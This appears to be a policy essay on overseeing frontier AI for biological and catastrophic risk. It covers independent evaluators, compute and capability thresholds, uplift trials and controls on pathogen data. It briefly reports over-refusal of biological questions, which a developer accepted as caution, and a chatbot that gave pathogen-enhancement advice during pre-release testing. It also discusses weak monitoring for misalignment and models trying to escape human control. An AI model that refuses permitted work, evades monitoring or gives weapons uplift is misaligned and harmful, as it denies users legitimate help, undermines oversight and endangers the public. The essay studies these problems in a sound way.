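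AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. British taxpayers fund it, so it does not need AI companies' money, but it does need their cooperation. The government set it up in 2023 without a statute and could close it, a weakness it shares with Bio-Chem 2020.

AISI does best on publication. It released a technical paper with its summary of the Zero Energy results. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 advanced AI systems and covers their abilities in chemistry, biology and cybersecurity. The Biological Sciences Experts Group never published anything similar.

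### Reviewing a company's private evidence

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates risks from advanced AI, depends more heavily on what companies are willing to show it. In early 2026 it ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

That October, METR reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend) was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

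The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This supports the 2006 committee's view that advisers need to see confidential material. But the reviewers relied on the internal report alone rather than on raw evidence, and Anthropic had written that report and decided what to include.

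Anthropic could also have removed passages from the review or stopped METR from publishing it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues wrote that Anthropic's comments had not changed their conclusions. But a company with a veto can suppress reviews it dislikes, so readers cannot assume that published reviews are typical.

METR relies on donations. It has said that it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free access to their models and computing credits. Social ties can also affect its independence, and SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points to METR's own admission that some of its staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw whatever access or authority it gives METR, which is a serious weakness regardless of those ties.

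The terms improved in a second review, which METR published on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data as well as the internal report. Anthropic could still remove confidential information, but METR had the right to disclose any removals and say whether they mattered to the findings. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

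A statute could make this kind of access permanent, as the 2006 committee wanted for its advisers, but it would not give evaluators a way to measure misalignment. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for finding out whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and that safety standards cannot rest on judgments that outsiders cannot examine. A test on a cyber range has a clear result, because the model either breaks into the network or fails, but evaluators have no equally clear test of what a model would try to do if it had the chance.

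## Rules that depend on what an AI model can do

Biosecurity researchers Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) apply the 2006 committee's criticism of lists to AI in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*. They quote the Lemon–Relman report's warning about the limits of any "agent-specific threat list" and recommend that testers examine what a biological AI model can do, rather than how it handles particular pathogens. A tester might check whether a model can design variants of a virus that escape immunity, whichever virus the user has in mind. The researchers would still keep lists for controlling access to whole organisms, much as LeDuc's committee wanted in 2010. Pannu had already written with Relman about the oversight of risky pathogen research.

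Pannu and colleagues were writing about what to test for, and using the same reasoning to decide who has legal duties takes a longer argument. AI companies replace their models within months, and an ability that appears in one model soon appears in others. A law that named today's dangerous models would miss most of the dangerous models a year later, so a developer's duties should depend on what its model can do.

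According to *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a newer National Academies report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, also favors conditional rules over blanket restrictions on biological research that uses AI. A capability threshold is a conditional rule. If a model can do a certain thing, its developer must add safeguards or stop.

The premise about named models is true but matters little, because AI laws seldom name the models they cover. Compute thresholds are the closest equivalent to the list. A legislature sets an amount of training computation, and the law applies to models trained with more. The threshold goes out of date as developers learn to build more capable models with the same computation.

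### Where the laws draw the line

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Because that is hard to judge, the Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, sometimes after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and it can change the threshold. It must publish a list of the models with systemic risk, which only records the results of the test.

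This is probably the closest law now in force to what the 2006 committee wanted. It uses compute as a quick check for a broader standard, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention uses its schedules, and experts can warn officials when the check has missed something. But the standard compares models with one another, and a model does not become safer when a better one comes out. Pannu and colleagues also point out that the Act excludes models used only for scientific research, which could exempt some of the biological models that worry them.

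California's SB 53, a 2025 law, is more rigid. It covers "frontier models", whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They excluded models below the compute threshold, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covered. Instead, the state's technology department will recommend changes each year. The 2006 committee would have welcomed this annual review, but the department can't make the changes itself, and the legislature can ignore its recommendations.

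California's law takes capability into account at a later stage, when each large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The think tank Brookings describes these as outcomes that could cause more than fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The plan must set out the company's own capability thresholds, an idea that a State Assembly committee had added to an earlier version of the bill. In effect, compute determines which companies must look for dangerous abilities, and each company decides what level of ability is too high. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety plans and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

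Three further proposals from members of Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. In a July version, the Office of Congresswoman Trahan (2026) sorted developers by size. The "large" tier began at $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in certain kinds of spending, and the "very large" tier at $5 billion and $10 billion. Trahan has since revised the bill.
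- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Schiff's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service on December 3, 2026, describes the target as the "most advanced" and "most dangerous" AI development.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before internal use. It would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing center limit "the rate of growth in capabilities". The announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promises rules for "frontier" AI that will adapt as the technology changes, but gives no threshold for what counts as frontier.

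The tiers in the July version of FRONTIER resemble a Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposal to base the scope of AI rules on characteristics of the developer, such as its yearly spending on AI research or compute. Accountants can check a company's spending, and it usually changes less abruptly than the abilities of its models. However, a spending threshold would miss a small company with a dangerous model.

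### A model below the threshold

A company with $20 million in revenue could train a general-purpose model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, using good training methods to make up for the model's modest size. Testers might then find that the model gives a novice substantial help toward making a known biological weapon.

The company trained the model with half the computation at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a twentieth of California's threshold, so California's law does not apply, whatever the testers found. The European Commission could designate the model, but only after learning of the result. The company is also too small for the "large" tier in the July version of FRONTIER. A rule with a capability threshold for biological weapons would cover the model as soon as the result came in.

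A rule based only on what a model can do works only if someone has tested the model. A company below every threshold has no legal reason to look for the abilities the rule covers, and finding them could cost it money. Such a rule would therefore need a cheaper way to decide who must run the tests, and regulators can use training compute for this if the threshold is low enough. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its threshold for other models. Developers above it had to report to the Commerce Department. Pannu and colleagues note that developers have since built genomic models that exceed it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

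### Whether capability can be measured

Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns help with existing weapons, and the higher one concerns novel weapons. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold (*System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). In November 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. In both cases Anthropic was judging its own model against its own standard. If a law attached duties to the same thresholds, regulators would need evidence strong enough to withstand a company's challenge.

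The best evidence would come from watching people try to do the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Some could use AI models, while the others had only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet group completed a core set of tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. Since so few people in either group finished, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It is good evidence about the mid-2025 models it tested, but weak evidence about the models available in December 2026, about a year and a half later.

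Written tests are much faster but can give a very different impression. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, a 2026 New York Times article, describes a study in which ChatGPT outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on difficult questions about laboratory procedures. A model could therefore cross a threshold based on exam questions while staying well below one based on what novices achieve in the laboratory. The tacit knowledge that Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley emphasize may explain much of the difference.

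In the summer of 2025 an AI company hired Relman to test its chatbot before release. The chatbot gave him advice on making a pathogen more dangerous and using it in an attack, including answers to questions he had not thought to ask. He told the Times that the company then added safeguards, which he considered insufficient, and that a confidentiality agreement prevented him from naming the chatbot.

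An expert like Relman can find dangers that nobody has written a test question for, but experts disagree about what they find. When the MIT genetic engineer Kevin Esvelt raised concerns about an answer from Claude, Anthropic's Alexandra Sanderford replied that there was "an enormous difference" between plausible text and what an attacker would need. Two virus experts told the Times they were concerned about what AI could do for people who already have laboratory skills, which a trial with novices cannot measure.

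SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* predicts that dangerous biological ability will emerge gradually, with no single clear threshold. LeDuc's committee had a similar worry in 2010, when it rejected predictions from genomes as a basis for criminal penalties. The AI proposals are generally milder, and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors have announced civil penalties, which makes a rough threshold easier to accept.

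OpenAI has suggested a more exact measure. In November 2026 its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. As The Next Web (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, their suggested yardstick was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a passage of N tokens (words or parts of words), the formula is:

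perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A better predictor has a lower perplexity. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options.

Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought the measure would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. Such training could make a model better at, for example, breaking into computer networks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Kaplan's objection is serious for lawmakers because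 a regulator can calculate perplexity precisely, as with compute, without learning whether the model is dangerous.

### The committee's case for openness

A rule that applies only above a capability threshold would exempt most models, which fits the 2006 committee's preference for openness. But people who favor capability-based rules often also want to restrict access to models or data, and the committee gave several reasons to distrust restrictions on scientific information.

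Its main reason was that defenders need information too. Advances often come from unrelated fields, as when biologists adapted methods for making computer chips to build dense arrays of DNA, so nobody can know in advance which results will matter. This reasoning applies fairly well to AI. Wittmann and Alexanian's work on DNA screening, for example, relied on freely available AI software. Restrictions on chatbots can also obstruct legitimate researchers, and Sanderford said that Anthropic accepted "some over-refusal" of biological questions in order to be cautious. Still, an AI company can give approved researchers fuller access than it gives the public, whereas a journal cannot control who reads a published paper.

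The National Academies committee also thought the life sciences were too broad to control, because work with possible harmful uses goes on in so many fields and countries. This problem is much smaller for the most capable AI models, because a regulator could realistically inspect the few companies that build them.

The objection about cost is weaker for AI, for the same reason. The committee cited a rough estimate that protecting nuclear secrets had cost the United States $1 trillion between 1940 and 1996, and it expected broad controls on biology to burden universities as well as companies. A company that spends billions of dollars on AI can afford good security and outside testing.

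The committee's warning about black markets is harder to dismiss. It thought restrictions would push information into channels that officials could not easily watch, or would draw attention to the information. When the health department asked a journal to suppress or alter a paper on the risk of botulinum toxin in the milk supply, many more people heard about the paper.

Open-weight models create a similar problem for AI, although they are usually legal. Anyone can download one, run it in private and try to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from general benchmark scores that on December 3 the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI (2026) put the gap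 in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Neither figure is about biology, but if the lag there is similar, restricting a closed model delays wider access to its abilities by months. That delay could be very useful if people use it to improve DNA screening or repair vulnerable networks, but of little use otherwise.

An American capability threshold could cover American developers of open-weight models, but it could not stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights. The committee thought that controlling biological information only in the United States would be "futile and likely counterproductive". That judgment is too strong for AI, since some of the most capable models are American and a delay has some value, but it is a fair warning against relying on national restrictions for long.

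Finally, the committee pointed out that biology had no culture of secrecy. Few molecular biologists had done classified research. In AI, companies keep their best models' weights to themselves, and Pannu and colleagues report that some will not publish their biosecurity tests in case the contents help an attacker. But academic researchers are under pressure to release their code and weights. New secrecy rules might therefore change little at Anthropic or OpenAI but a great deal in a university laboratory that builds biological models.

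The committee's reasons are strongest against restricting the data that scientists use. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of control over pathogen data, based on how much each kind might add to an AI model's dangerous abilities. Most biological data would be at the lowest level, with no restrictions. The highest level would cover data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more transmissible, more harmful or better at evading immunity. Researchers using especially sensitive data would run their code on a secure computing system and take away only results that had passed a check.

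Some evidence suggests that withholding data limits what a model can do. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, and the model did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. Some of Bloomfield's coauthors later trained it further on viruses that infect people, and its predictions improved. Leaving data out of an open model therefore gives limited protection when other people can get the data and train the model on it. This is why Bloomfield and colleagues want to control the data itself.

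Pannu and Bloomfield worked on both papers. In 2025 they cited the Lemon–Relman report on the difficulty of restricting scientific information and called for "a scalpel rather than an ax". In their data proposal, they try to follow that advice by focusing on newly created data and lifting the controls for any pathogen that causes a significant outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues also argue that controlling the most sensitive data could make it safer to release AI models openly. But they concede that some models already use genetic sequences alone to predict how well a virus will thrive. If that approach works widely, controls on detailed experimental data will achieve less.

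The 2006 committee would have had good reason to resist much of this data proposal, because vaccine designers need to know how viruses escape immunity and laboratories abroad could keep publishing the data. The committee allowed rare exceptions, and it asked scientists and intelligence agencies to define them narrowly and publicly. The proposal's highest level might qualify. The level just above unrestricted data would be much harder to defend on the committee's terms, because it includes ordinary genetic sequences from viruses that infect animals and plants.
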